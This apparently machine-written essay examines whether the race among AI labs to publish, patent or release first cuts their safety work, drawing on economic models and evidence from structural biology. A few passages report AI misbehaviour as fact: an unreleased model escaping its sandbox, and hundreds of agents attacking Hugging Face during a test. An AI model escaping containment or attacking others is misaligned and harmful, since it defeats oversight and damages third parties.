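# The race to be first in AI research and its cost to safety work

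## What does the argument say?

Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) compete to be first with new results and models, and many people argue that this leads the companies to do less safety work than the danger of their systems requires. They reason that whoever publishes, patents or releases first takes most of the reward, so a company that stops to test its system risks losing that reward to a rival.

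The argument is mainly about frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Safety work means the testing, research, monitoring and safeguards that a lab uses to prevent harm from a model. In a typical recent version of the argument, Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that intense competition may push the labs into a "race to the bottom", in which they sacrifice safety for the next product.

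### Four premises

Put that way, it sounds like a single observation about corporate haste. It actually rests on four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The first to finish takes most of the reward.
2. Safety work uses time or resources that a lab could otherwise spend on speed.
3. Rivals are close enough that a delay could cost the lab its place.
4. The lab bears only part of the harm that its system may cause.

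The argument can be illustrated with invented figures for a lab that could skip a four-week test before releasing a model. Coming first is worth $10 billion more to the lab than coming second, and skipping the test raises its chance of coming first by five percentage points, so skipping gains it $500 million on average. Skipping also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 billion. If the lab would have to pay for only a tenth of that damage, its own expected cost is $100 million, which is less than its expected gain, so it skips the test.

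Changing one figure at a time shows that the conclusion needs all four premises, with one qualification. If first place is worth only $1 billion more than second, skipping the test gains $50 million and the lab runs it. Skipping gains nothing if the test can run alongside other work without delaying the release, or if the nearest rival is a year behind. If the lab would have to pay for all the damage, it weighs a $500 million gain against a $1 billion cost and runs the test. The qualification is that a large enough prize (here, anything above $20 billion) would still tempt a lab that expected to pay for all the damage. A lab may also neglect testing for other reasons, such as overconfidence or disbelief in the danger, so evidence of thin testing does not by itself show that a race caused it.

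In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) defended versions of all four premises and acknowledged their weak points. They listed the usual rewards for moving first: a company can patent or hide its innovations, make it costly for customers to switch, and reach scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. But latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait until regulations are clearer. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues accepted that this might prove true of AI, and described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Their argument also covers a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a finish line. Being faster still benefits a company in such a race,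 as long as the leader gains something from its lead and nobody has yet made that lead permanent.

Safety work can contribute to a lab's speed. The argument requires only that it contribute less than other uses of the same people and computers, which is easier to defend than the claim that it contributes nothing. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for testing), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Training and safety work evidently drew on the same resources, but in this case the lab made the opposite choice from the one the argument predicts.

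A company with a long lead can give up some of it and still be first. Askell and colleagues noted that the further the front-runner is ahead of the company in second place, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a possible slowdown with staff in September 2026 and wanted competing labs to join it. This suggests that OpenAI's leadership had rivals in mind, as one would expect if Altman worried about being overtaken, but it doesn't show how close those rivals were.

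The claim about harm is ordinary economics. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from the company. Askell and colleagues argued that AI makes this problem worse. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on third parties, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight. They also raised the counterexample of drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. If that is right, a strong reward for being first can coexist with careful testing, and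 the argument is much stronger if AI labs have to pay for little of the harm they cause.

### Four ways to be first

People say that a lab came "first" when they mean quite different achievements. One is publishing a result, for which the reward is priority, the credit that goes to whoever makes a discovery public first. Researchers say that a rival who publishes the same result before them has "scooped" them. Priority builds reputation, which brings jobs, prizes, funding and, for a company, recruits. It gives no legal control over the discovery, so others may use the result as soon as it is published. *What is intellectual property?* (2020), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, explains that copyright protects the wording of a paper but generally does not cover ideas, procedures or mathematical concepts.

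A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years. In return, the owner must publish the full details. The invention has to be useful, new and not obvious to someone with average knowledge of the field. Many countries refuse patents on scientific theories and mathematical methods, which is a problem for AI researchers because advances in their field are often mathematical. When two inventors reach the same invention independently, usually only the first to apply can get the patent. Economists call the resulting contest a patent race.

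A lab can also get ahead and keep its methods secret. The law protects such knowledge as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret, only a limited group knows it, and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Software algorithms and source code can qualify. The protection needs no registration and has no time limit, but WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets explains that the owner cannot stop a rival that develops the same thing independently or works it out by taking a product apart. The rival may even patent it. Two companies can lawfully hold the same trade secret, so the law doesn't reward the first to develop it, who benefits only from the head start while it lasts.

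Finally, a lab can be first to release a model, meaning to make it available to customers or the public. This is different from announcing a result or using a model inside the lab. A release brings in sales, and perhaps customers who then find it hard to leave. A company may own a trademark in the model's name and copyright in its code, but being first to market is not itself a form of intellectual property. WIPO's web page *What is Intellectual Property?* lists six types: patents, copyright, trademarks, industrial designs, geographical indications and trade secrets.

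A patent and a secret technical lead can count as intellectual property, while priority and an early release do not. The first premise, that "the first takes most of the reward", is close to literally true for patents, because the law can shut the loser of a patent race out of the market. The second lab to release a model is not shut out, and only evidence about the market can show whether it earns much less than the first. Patents are a poor fit for the fourth premise, which concerns harm, because filing an application puts no model into anyone's hands, whereas a hasty release can expose millions of people to a fault. Evidence about one kind of race therefore does not automatically carry over to another.

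### Why safety work takes time

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety work at each stage of a model's life. During research, the lab contains the model in sandboxes. During internal use, the lab tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Once customers have access, the lab needs protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. More money or computing power can speed up some of this work, but other parts take weeks or months however much a lab spends.

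A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a pathogen. Giving the model exam questions is quick, but the danger depends on what people can do with the model's help, and measuring that requires human participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate. The LLMs alone often did better still, so testing only the models would have given a different result from testing their users.

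Those tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used the models. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and tended to be short or to involve ten people or fewer. The paper concerns AI assistance as it stood in mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, which gives an idea of the pace.

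Tests that need no volunteers can also take a long time, because a worrying first result calls for more tests. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1, after further evaluations. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding obliged the company to do still more work to put stronger safeguards in place.

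Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Outsiders who do this have to obtain access, learn how the system works and then try things that the developers did not think of. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often receive limited time, access and information, which can make their results less rigorous. The paper did not show that competition is the reason. Still, outside testing is easy to shorten, since a lab can cut the schedule and truthfully report that outsiders tested the model.

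Safety work also includes monitoring agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent leaves a record of what it did, which a person or a program has to read. In the summer of 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a contained test. In August, Semafor reported that three outside investigators had spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Routine monitoring relies more on automation than this after-the-fact investigation did, but people still have to build the monitors, check them and decide how to respond to alarms. The attacks also happened during a test, before any release, so delaying releases alone does not address the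 whole danger.

### Origins of the argument

The idea that wanting to be first distorts behaviour is older than the AI industry. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton published *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, which asked why scientists, even great ones, fight so bitterly over who found something first. He argued that science prizes originality above almost everything else and rewards it with recognition. Once scientists publish a discovery, anyone may use it, and they keep only the credit. Merton thought that so much emphasis on originality could also drive some people to misconduct. He was explaining quarrels and fraud among scientists, and did not discuss dangerous products.

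In economics, Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) began a line of mathematical models in which companies spend on research to win a patent before their rivals. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied a race model to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams can give up safety to move faster.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues explicitly compared AI development to a patent race, but only in one hedged sentence and a footnote. They imagined several companies working on a similar system, each of which values second place less than first and third less than second. Such companies, they wrote, will probably enter a race whose dynamics "may be similar" to those of a patent race. The footnote adds that patent races are good for innovation but duplicate effort. They borrowed the ranking of the prizes from patent races and called the contest "winner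 takes more". They did not argue that AI labs were racing for patents, which they described as one of several ways for a leader to stay ahead.

Their own account of the danger runs as follows. One company cuts its safety work to go faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to catch up. At the end the companies stand roughly where they stood before, with riskier systems. To see when a company would refuse to join in, let *a* be its payoff if it and its rival both keep up their safety work, *b* if only the rival cuts, *c* if only the company itself cuts, and *d* if both cut. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps up its safety work, the company should do the same when

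*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

If the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so cutting safety work is better whatever the rival does, even though both companies would prefer 3 each to 1 each. If fines reduce the payoff from cutting alone from 4 to 2, the condition becomes *p* > ½, and the company keeps up its safety work if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Under payoffs like these, labs' beliefs about each other can start or prevent a race, even if those beliefs are false.

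Askell and colleagues warned that this game is simpler than the real situation. Companies can cut safety work by degrees, or without realising it, and they interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. They also did not treat competition as bad in itself. A price war has the same structure, since every company would be better off if all of them held back, but the public benefits from the price war. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 post that proposes shared safety standards for the industry, likewise credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

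## Why would a race for credit or patents shorten checking?

A researcher who has found something new must decide when to stop checking it and publish. Another month of checking makes the result more reliable, but it also gives a rival another month to publish first. Economists treat this as a stopping problem, and in their models a reward for being first can shorten checking even when everyone is competent and honest.

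### When to stop

In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti modelled a race between two researchers. Each has a breakthrough at a random moment, keeps it secret, and chooses how long to develop the idea before disclosing it. More development time increases the reward, up to a point, but whoever discloses first takes all of it. Neither researcher knows whether the other has had a breakthrough until she has lost. Disclosure can mean submitting a paper, applying for a patent or putting a product on the market.

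In 1856 a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace left Charles Darwin torn between completing a full account of natural selection and quickly publishing a sketch. He kept working on the full account until 1858, when a parcel from Wallace showed him that he was about to lose priority. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men that July.

The rule for stopping is simple when the danger from rivals is constant. Let *Q*(*m*) be the quality of the work after *m* months, *r* the rate at which a delayed reward loses value, and λ the monthly rate at which a rival publishes first. By waiting slightly longer, the researcher gains the growth in quality and risks losing everything she has built so far. She should stop when the two balance:

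*Q*′(*m*) / *Q*(*m*) = *r* + λ.

Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that quality after *m* months is 1 − exp(−*m*/4), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A scooped team gets nothing, and *r* is 0.02 a month. The best stopping time is then

*m* = 4 ln(1 + 0.25 / (λ + 0.02)).

| Monthly rate of being scooped (λ) | Months of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
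| 0 | 10.4 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.44 |

If the risk of a rival beating her is roughly 10% a month, the researcher does less than half the work she would do without a rival. Most of the improvement comes in the first few months, so she drops the slow, late checks first.

Researchers can spend less time checking and still produce better work if their tools improve. If better tools doubled the speed of checking in this example, so that quality became 1 − exp(−*m*/2), a researcher facing the highest risk in the table would stop even sooner, after 1.9 months, but quality would rise from 0.44 to 0.61. Bobtcheff and colleagues also found in their general model that researchers who benefit from technological progress while they develop an idea can produce better work in less time. Quality falls when breakthroughs become more frequent but development doesn't speed up.

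In their model, secrecy also preserves some time for checking. Each researcher takes time to check her work because her rival may not have made the breakthrough yet. If both knew that they had made it at the same moment, each would try to publish just ahead of the other, and the time for checking would shrink to nothing.

### Why important work may be the most rushed

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, added the decision to enter a race. In their model, scientists see how much acclaim a project would bring, decide how much to invest in trying to start it, and, once they have started, choose how long to work. Acclaim multiplies the whole reward, so a scientist facing the same rivals would spend as long on an important project as on a minor one. But important projects attract more investment, which makes competition from rivals more likely. The model therefore predicts that the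 most important projects are the most rushed and the worst executed, and Hill and Stein's measurements of protein structures support this.

Hill and Stein also dropped the assumption that the loser gets nothing. They prove that scientists rush more when first place is worth much more than second, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when a rival is likely to have entered. If both places earn equal credit, scientists take as long as they would without competition. A planner who cared only about the knowledge, not who produced it, would choose the same amount of time.

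Suppose that, in the invented example, a scooped researcher can still publish for half the credit and, as before, does not learn that she has lost until she finishes. At λ = 0.3 she now works for about 7.0 months instead of 2.3, and quality rises from 0.44 to 0.83. This is partly because a rival has probably published by month seven, so she has little left to lose by waiting.

However, Hill and Stein conclude that if the total credit is fixed, giving more of it to the runner-up may discourage people from starting projects, which could outweigh the gain in quality. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette notes this in a 2021 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, and adds that rushing does less damage where others can cheaply finish the job. A second team can easily extend an incomplete dataset of bird species, but improving a protein structure usually means paying for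 the experiment again.

These models apply only partly to safety work, because "quality" in them means whatever raises the researcher's own reward. A test that mainly protects outsiders adds little to that reward, so a self-interested researcher might skip it even without a rival.

### What patent-race models add

The older theory of patent races is about spending and speed. In Loury's 1979 model, several identical firms each make one investment in research at the start. A larger investment buys a higher chance of success at every moment, and the first firm to succeed wins the whole prize. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, wrote a firm's expected profit in this model as

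*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*),

where *x* is the firm's research effort, *c*(*x*) its cost, *X* the total effort of all firms, *V* the prize and *r* the discount rate. The expected wait for a discovery is 1/*X*. When one firm tries harder, it improves its own chances partly by taking the prize away from others. It ignores their loss, and so, as Loury showed, each firm spends more than is best for society.

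When more firms join the race, each puts in less effort because its chance of winning falls, but total effort still rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the prize is 1, the discount rate is 10% a year and effort *x* costs *x*²/2. Two firms each choose an effort of about 0.50, and the expected wait until one succeeds is one year. With four firms, each chooses about 0.42 and the expected wait falls to seven months.

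In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) instead have firms pay for research continuously until someone succeeds. With this change, each firm works faster as rivals join. A firm that wins collects the prize but gives up its place in the continuing race. More rivals make that place worth less, so the firm has more to gain from winning now. The two models differ on whether each firm speeds up, but in both, more competitors bring the discovery sooner.

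Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research may push innovation beyond the level that is best for society, with research that is "excessively fast" and takes too few risks. Risk here means the chance that a project fails, not danger to the public.

No firm can pull ahead in these models, because past research has no effect on its present chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets experience accumulate. If there is room for only one firm to make a profit and the follower can never overtake, even a tiny head start makes the follower give up, leaving the leader without competition. Competition returns when a follower can overtake the leader, either because the research has several stages or because firms learn of each other's progress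 only after a delay. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap between them narrows. These results support the premise that a race needs close rivals, and they also mean that a race may die out by itself.

The patent-race models described so far end at discovery, so the firms in them have nothing to check. They explain why competitors hurry, but a firm can hurry by hiring more people and still test its invention thoroughly. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) combined a patent race with the choice of when to stop. In their model, firms keep improving an invention after the breakthrough and may patent it too early for fear that a rival will patent first. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model to the American seed-breeding industry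 of the late 1980s and calculated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms chose. That figure depends heavily on the model, because they could not observe how fast a new seed gains value with further research and had to choose growth rates that roughly matched the industry's research times and returns. They also found reasons why firms may patent too late, such as ignoring the money that competitors waste on the same problem in the meantime.

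### How patent rules set the clock

Patent law determines what a researcher has to finish before a rival does. Most countries give a patent to the first person to file for it, but the United States historically gave it to the first to invent (Sharp, 2013). Under the old rule, an inventor could hope to prove in court that she had the idea before a rival who filed sooner. The United States moved to first-to-file in the spring of 2013, and Hopenhayn and Squintani thought the change probably made the fear of losing a patent race more important.

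American law also lets an inventor claim a date quickly by filing a provisional application, which the patent office does not examine, and following it with a full application within a year. A reader commenting on the patent law blog Patently-O's post *Provisional Patent Application Filings* (2016) noted that the provisional filing date does not count toward the patent's term, so the inventor gains a year of protection at the end. The reader added that this is worth little for inventions with a short life, which may well include methods for training AI models.

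Publishing can also set a deadline for filing a patent. An inventor who describes her invention in public has one year to apply for an American patent. Enago's *Should Researchers Publish or Patent First?* lists Australia, South Korea and Japan among the other countries with grace periods, usually of six or twelve months. European law is stricter. With narrow exceptions, an inventor's own paper or talk counts against her if it comes before the application. Patent attorneys at Maucher Jenkins therefore tell researchers to file before they publish, whatever the country. A scientist with a conference deadline who follows this advice has to file earlier too.

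Several legal scholars think that these rules leave inventions half-finished. Cotropia (2009), in *The Folly of Early Filing in Patent Law*, argued that patent law encourages inventors to "file early, file often", which produces too many patents on underdeveloped technology. He proposed requiring inventors to build something that works for its intended purpose before the patent office examines their applications. Lemley similarly complained in *Ready for Patenting* that, under the 2011 law that introduced first-to-file, inventors who take the time to build and test an invention may lose their rights to someone who filed without doing so.

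The law does set a minimum, and a patent filed too early can be worthless. Patently-O's *Billups-Rothenberg v. ARUP* (2011) describes a patent concerning the gene behind hemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. When the inventors filed, nobody in the field knew the sequences of the gene and its mutations. The appeals court ruled that later knowledge could not make up for this, and the patent failed. Abramowicz (2007), in *The Danger of Underdeveloped Patent Prospects*, accepted that requiring a substantial achievement before granting a patent reduces the problem, but thought it might persist for some inventions, especially in genomics. Ouellette argues in *Pierson, Peer Review, and Patent Law* that many applicants still receive patents before they have shown that the invention is likely to work.

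These arguments mostly concern whether an invention works and whether anyone will develop it, rather than whether it is dangerous.

### Filing first and testing afterwards

The main objection to treating patent and priority races as a threat to safety is that filing a patent application releases nothing, so a lab that feared a rival could file at once and then test its system for as long as it liked. A preprint, a paper that researchers post online before peer review, can secure credit in the same way.

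In the invented example, suppose the researcher who faces the highest risk of being scooped can file for a patent after two months, and the filing shuts out every rival, so that λ is zero from then on. If her reward still depends on the quality of the finished product, she works until month 10.4, as she would with no competitors. Without the patent she would have stopped after 2.3 months. A race to file can therefore lead to more testing before release than a market with no patents.

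Drug companies usually patent a molecule before they test it in people, then spend years on trials. The patent prevents others from selling the same molecule in the meantime, and regulators will not allow sales until the trials are complete. But the 20-year patent term keeps running during the trials, and a rival may still reach the market first with a different drug for the same disease. University inventors can do the same on a small scale. BioProcess International's *Patent Before Publish* describes an assistant professor whose university filed a provisional application before she published her paper. Development continued after the filing, and a company that licensed her technology now aims to take it into clinical trials.

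Filing a patent before testing is finished works when the inventor can already describe the invention fully, the remaining tests concern its safety or usefulness, and the patent covers what customers will eventually pay for. Something must also make the inventor do the tests, as regulation does for drug companies. Securing priority removes a reason to hurry but doesn't create a reason to check, and a researcher who already has the credit may move on to the next project.

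Filing early works badly when testing is likely to change the invention. The law firm Hodgson Russ warns its clients that an application gives a priority date only for what it discloses, so an early filing may not cover the version that emerges from testing. The firm advises companies to consider waiting until testing is complete, but a company that waits risks a rival filing first. Bobtcheff and colleagues also model immature applications as less likely to succeed, and cite evidence that only 11.4% of American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 became patents without further examination.

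Posting a preprint does not give a researcher time to check its claim before other people see it. If the result may be wrong, posting it first and checking it later is the haste that the stopping models describe. The researcher can correct errors in a later version, but other people may already have relied on the first.

Disclosure can itself be dangerous. If a paper describes a way to give AI models a hazardous ability, someone else can use the method without testing anything, however long the researchers postpone their own release. A preprint makes the details public immediately, while filing a patent can at least delay this, since patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing.

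The objection is weakest when the reward comes from customers. A patent on one training method does not stop a rival from releasing a comparable model built with another, and a preprint does not secure a place in the market. For a lab that competes on releases, λ is the rate at which rivals bring out models that the lab's customers would choose instead, and the lab cannot lower that rate by filing anything.

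## Are people less careful when they compete to be first?

The stopping models predict that researchers who fear a rival will cut their checking short, and that the most important projects will suffer most. These predictions are very hard to test in most sciences, because nobody records how long a project took or scores the finished work on a common scale. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, do both, and the most detailed evidence on haste comes from their field.

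### Racing to solve a protein

A biologist usually determines a protein's structure by growing crystals of it, passing X-rays through them and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. She uploads the model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which keeps it hidden until about the time her paper comes out, so her rivals cannot see her progress.

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures from the archive, each the first of its kind. They needed a measure of each quantity in their model:

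- Potential is how important a protein looks before anyone has solved it. Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts that a biologist would know in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in where papers ranked by citations.
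- Competition means that a structure was in a priority race. Hill and Stein counted a race when the losing team had already uploaded a near-identical structure by the time the winner's became public.
- Working time runs from the day the biologist collected her X-ray data to the day she uploaded the model. It leaves out the months she spent growing crystals, so Hill and Stein were more cautious about this measure than about the others.
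- Quality combines three technical scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the biologist set aside while building it, and how much of the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles. A dull protein can score as well as a famous one.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th, excluding a group of publicly funded projects that they later used as a comparison. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a priority race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points (more than 60%) higher for high-potential ones. Biologists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which roughly means that a typical one was worse than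 three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

Some of the quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Large proteins are harder, and Hill and Stein found that size predicts quality well, but adjusting for size shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Careless biologists choosing the famous proteins would not fully explain the gap either, because a gap of about half a standard deviation remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person. In that comparison, however, the difference in working time was no longer statistically significant.

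### Scientists with less to gain from winning

The publicly funded structural-genomics groups offer a better test. From the early 2000s, they set out to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins so that other scientists could build on the results. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they had much less to gain from being first. If important proteins are harder to solve for reasons other than size, these groups should have struggled with them too.

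Quality fell as potential rose in both groups, but it fell more steeply in the ordinary labs. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in those labs, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. On the same comparison, competition shortened the work on high-potential structures by more than four months. For the least important proteins, where rivals were rare, the two groups produced work of about the same quality.

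Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably too low. Structural-genomics groups publish some papers and may care a little about being first, in which case comparing ordinary labs with them subtracts part of the real effect. But the estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both groups equally. It would be too high if ordinary labs took on the harder proteins among the important ones.

The structural-genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often had no paper to write, so a short project isn't necessarily a careless one. It is more telling that ordinary labs spent less time on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more.

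As another check, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more competitors because they are more useful in medicine, but they are no more complex. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, researchers spent about two months less working on them, and the quality of the results was 0.2 standard deviations lower. The comparison isolates the effect of competition only if nothing else about human proteins affects quality, which is hard to prove.

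### What scientists say they would skip

None of this involved random assignment, so Hill and Stein also ran an experiment inside a survey. They asked structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Some read that there was less than a 10% chance that anyone else was working on it, and others read that the chance was above 90%. The 309 who completed the survey expected to need 17 months without a likely rival and 11 months with one.

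The survey also asked which of six checks, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the computer code, the biologist would do before submitting a paper. A likely rival lowered the average score by 3.4%. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the most substantial checks, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

The respondents would give up about a third of their time but very little of their checking. They may have planned to work harder, or to do each check less thoroughly, which yes, maybe and no answers would not show. People may also dislike admitting that they would skip a check, even in an anonymous survey. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

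Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in nine other fields, from ecology to optics. They contacted nearly 100,000 people and received 8,237 complete responses. With two samples of structural biologists included, they had 11 estimates of how a rival affects checking. Ten suggested that a rival reduces checking, and nine of the 11 were statistically significant. In another question, they varied whether the imaginary project was likely to appear in a top journal or a mid-ranking one. In every field, scientists who read about the top journal thought, on average, that a rival was more likely, but the difference was unusually large in structural biology. The link between importance and haste is therefore probably weaker in other fields.

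### The cost of doing it again

A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes finer detail. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs missed a commonly cited threshold for drug design, though racing did not cause all of these failures. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure misses the threshold.

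Other scientists later made up much of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimated how good each structure would have been if a structural-genomics group had solved it, then looked for later, better versions in the archive. These versions closed about 75% of the gap between the original structures and the estimates. The first improvement took 3.1 years to appear, on average, and usually meant repeating the experiment.

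Repeating a structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The top of that range counts every repeated structure, including thousands that were no better than the original. Counting only repeats that improved on the original, at $120,000 each, gives about $2.5 billion, close to the roughly $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project. Even this figure assumes that the improvements would have been unnecessary without racing, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

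### How much second place costs

Such haste would make sense if the loser of a race got almost nothing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested this using 1,611 races in the same archive between 1999 and 2017. In each race, both teams had finished their structures before either became public, so the losers could not have given up halfway or copied the winners.

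Scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but they were nearly 20% less likely to reach one of the top ten journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. The winner got 56% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the difference came from the journal, since the gap in citations was about 4% among papers in the same journal.

Competing papers that came out within a month of each other received equal numbers of citations. Papers that came out about eight months after the winner received around half as many. Some of those late teams may have had weaker projects or chosen to delay, so the lag may not explain the whole difference.

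A lab's reputation could matter more than being first. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the two labs' combined citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6% less likely to be adding structures to the archive, and their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for newcomers. Young scientists therefore have more reason to hurry than the split in citations suggests.

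Most scientists nevertheless expected much worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists about an imaginary project that they had just completed.

| | Scientists' average estimate | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the imaginary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
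| Citations lost by being scooped | 59% | 21% | 14% |

A scientist's average loss from the risk of being scooped is roughly the chance of it happening multiplied by the citations lost when it does. This comes to about 16% of a paper's citations by scientists' own estimates, but about 1% by the records. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the archive reveals only races to solve nearly identical molecules, while a scientist may feel scooped by a paper that merely overlaps with hers. But the gap is large, and in the stopping models a researcher decides when to stop based on the risk she believes she faces. If these beliefs are typical, much of the haste in structural biology comes from researchers overestimating the threat from rivals.

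Scientists who learned before finishing that they had lost the race usually did not rush out a second-rate version. Those who carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded their work when they lost, and they often added more structures or studied what the protein does. The records leave out teams that gave up, so these findings apply only to those that persisted.

### Games with a rival

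A laboratory game can come close to showing what the same people would have done without competitors, which archives cannot show. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave 260 students grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and asked them to guess the more common colour. Students could turn over as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but each one took time. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one lost 15 cents.

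Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded moves of an earlier student who had played alone. If the earlier student had already guessed a grid correctly, a slower guess earned nothing. The journal approved the hypotheses and planned analysis before data collection, so Tiokhin and Derex could not choose their predictions to suit the results.

Students with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were seven percentage points less likely to guess correctly. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster instead of turning over fewer tiles. Competition still reduced the number of tiles they turned over by 3.1 and their accuracy by seven percentage points. Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that competition made students do the arithmetic faster, although the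 result was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

The hurried students also did not appear to earn less per minute by guessing early, but anyone relying on their answers would have received more wrong ones. AI labs present the same problem on a larger scale, because a company gains from speed while others bear part of the harm.

Tiokhin and Derex used a mathematical model to show that the best way to play depends on how careful the rival is. A player does best by guessing at the same time as a rival who turns over many tiles, or slightly earlier. If the rival guesses after very few, she should take her time, because the rival will often be wrong and leave the reward unclaimed. *Rivals in the dark*, an earlier study of people choosing between uncertain options, found the opposite for quick rivals. In that study, competitors could take the better option while a player was still gathering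 information. Simulations showed that a player who expects quick rivals should search very little, and real participants did cut their search drastically.

In the tile game, a wrong guess wins nothing, so careful players can benefit from their rivals' haste. A company that releases a faulty product, however, may still win customers before anyone notices the fault, which gives its competitors less reason to wait.

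### An AI race in miniature

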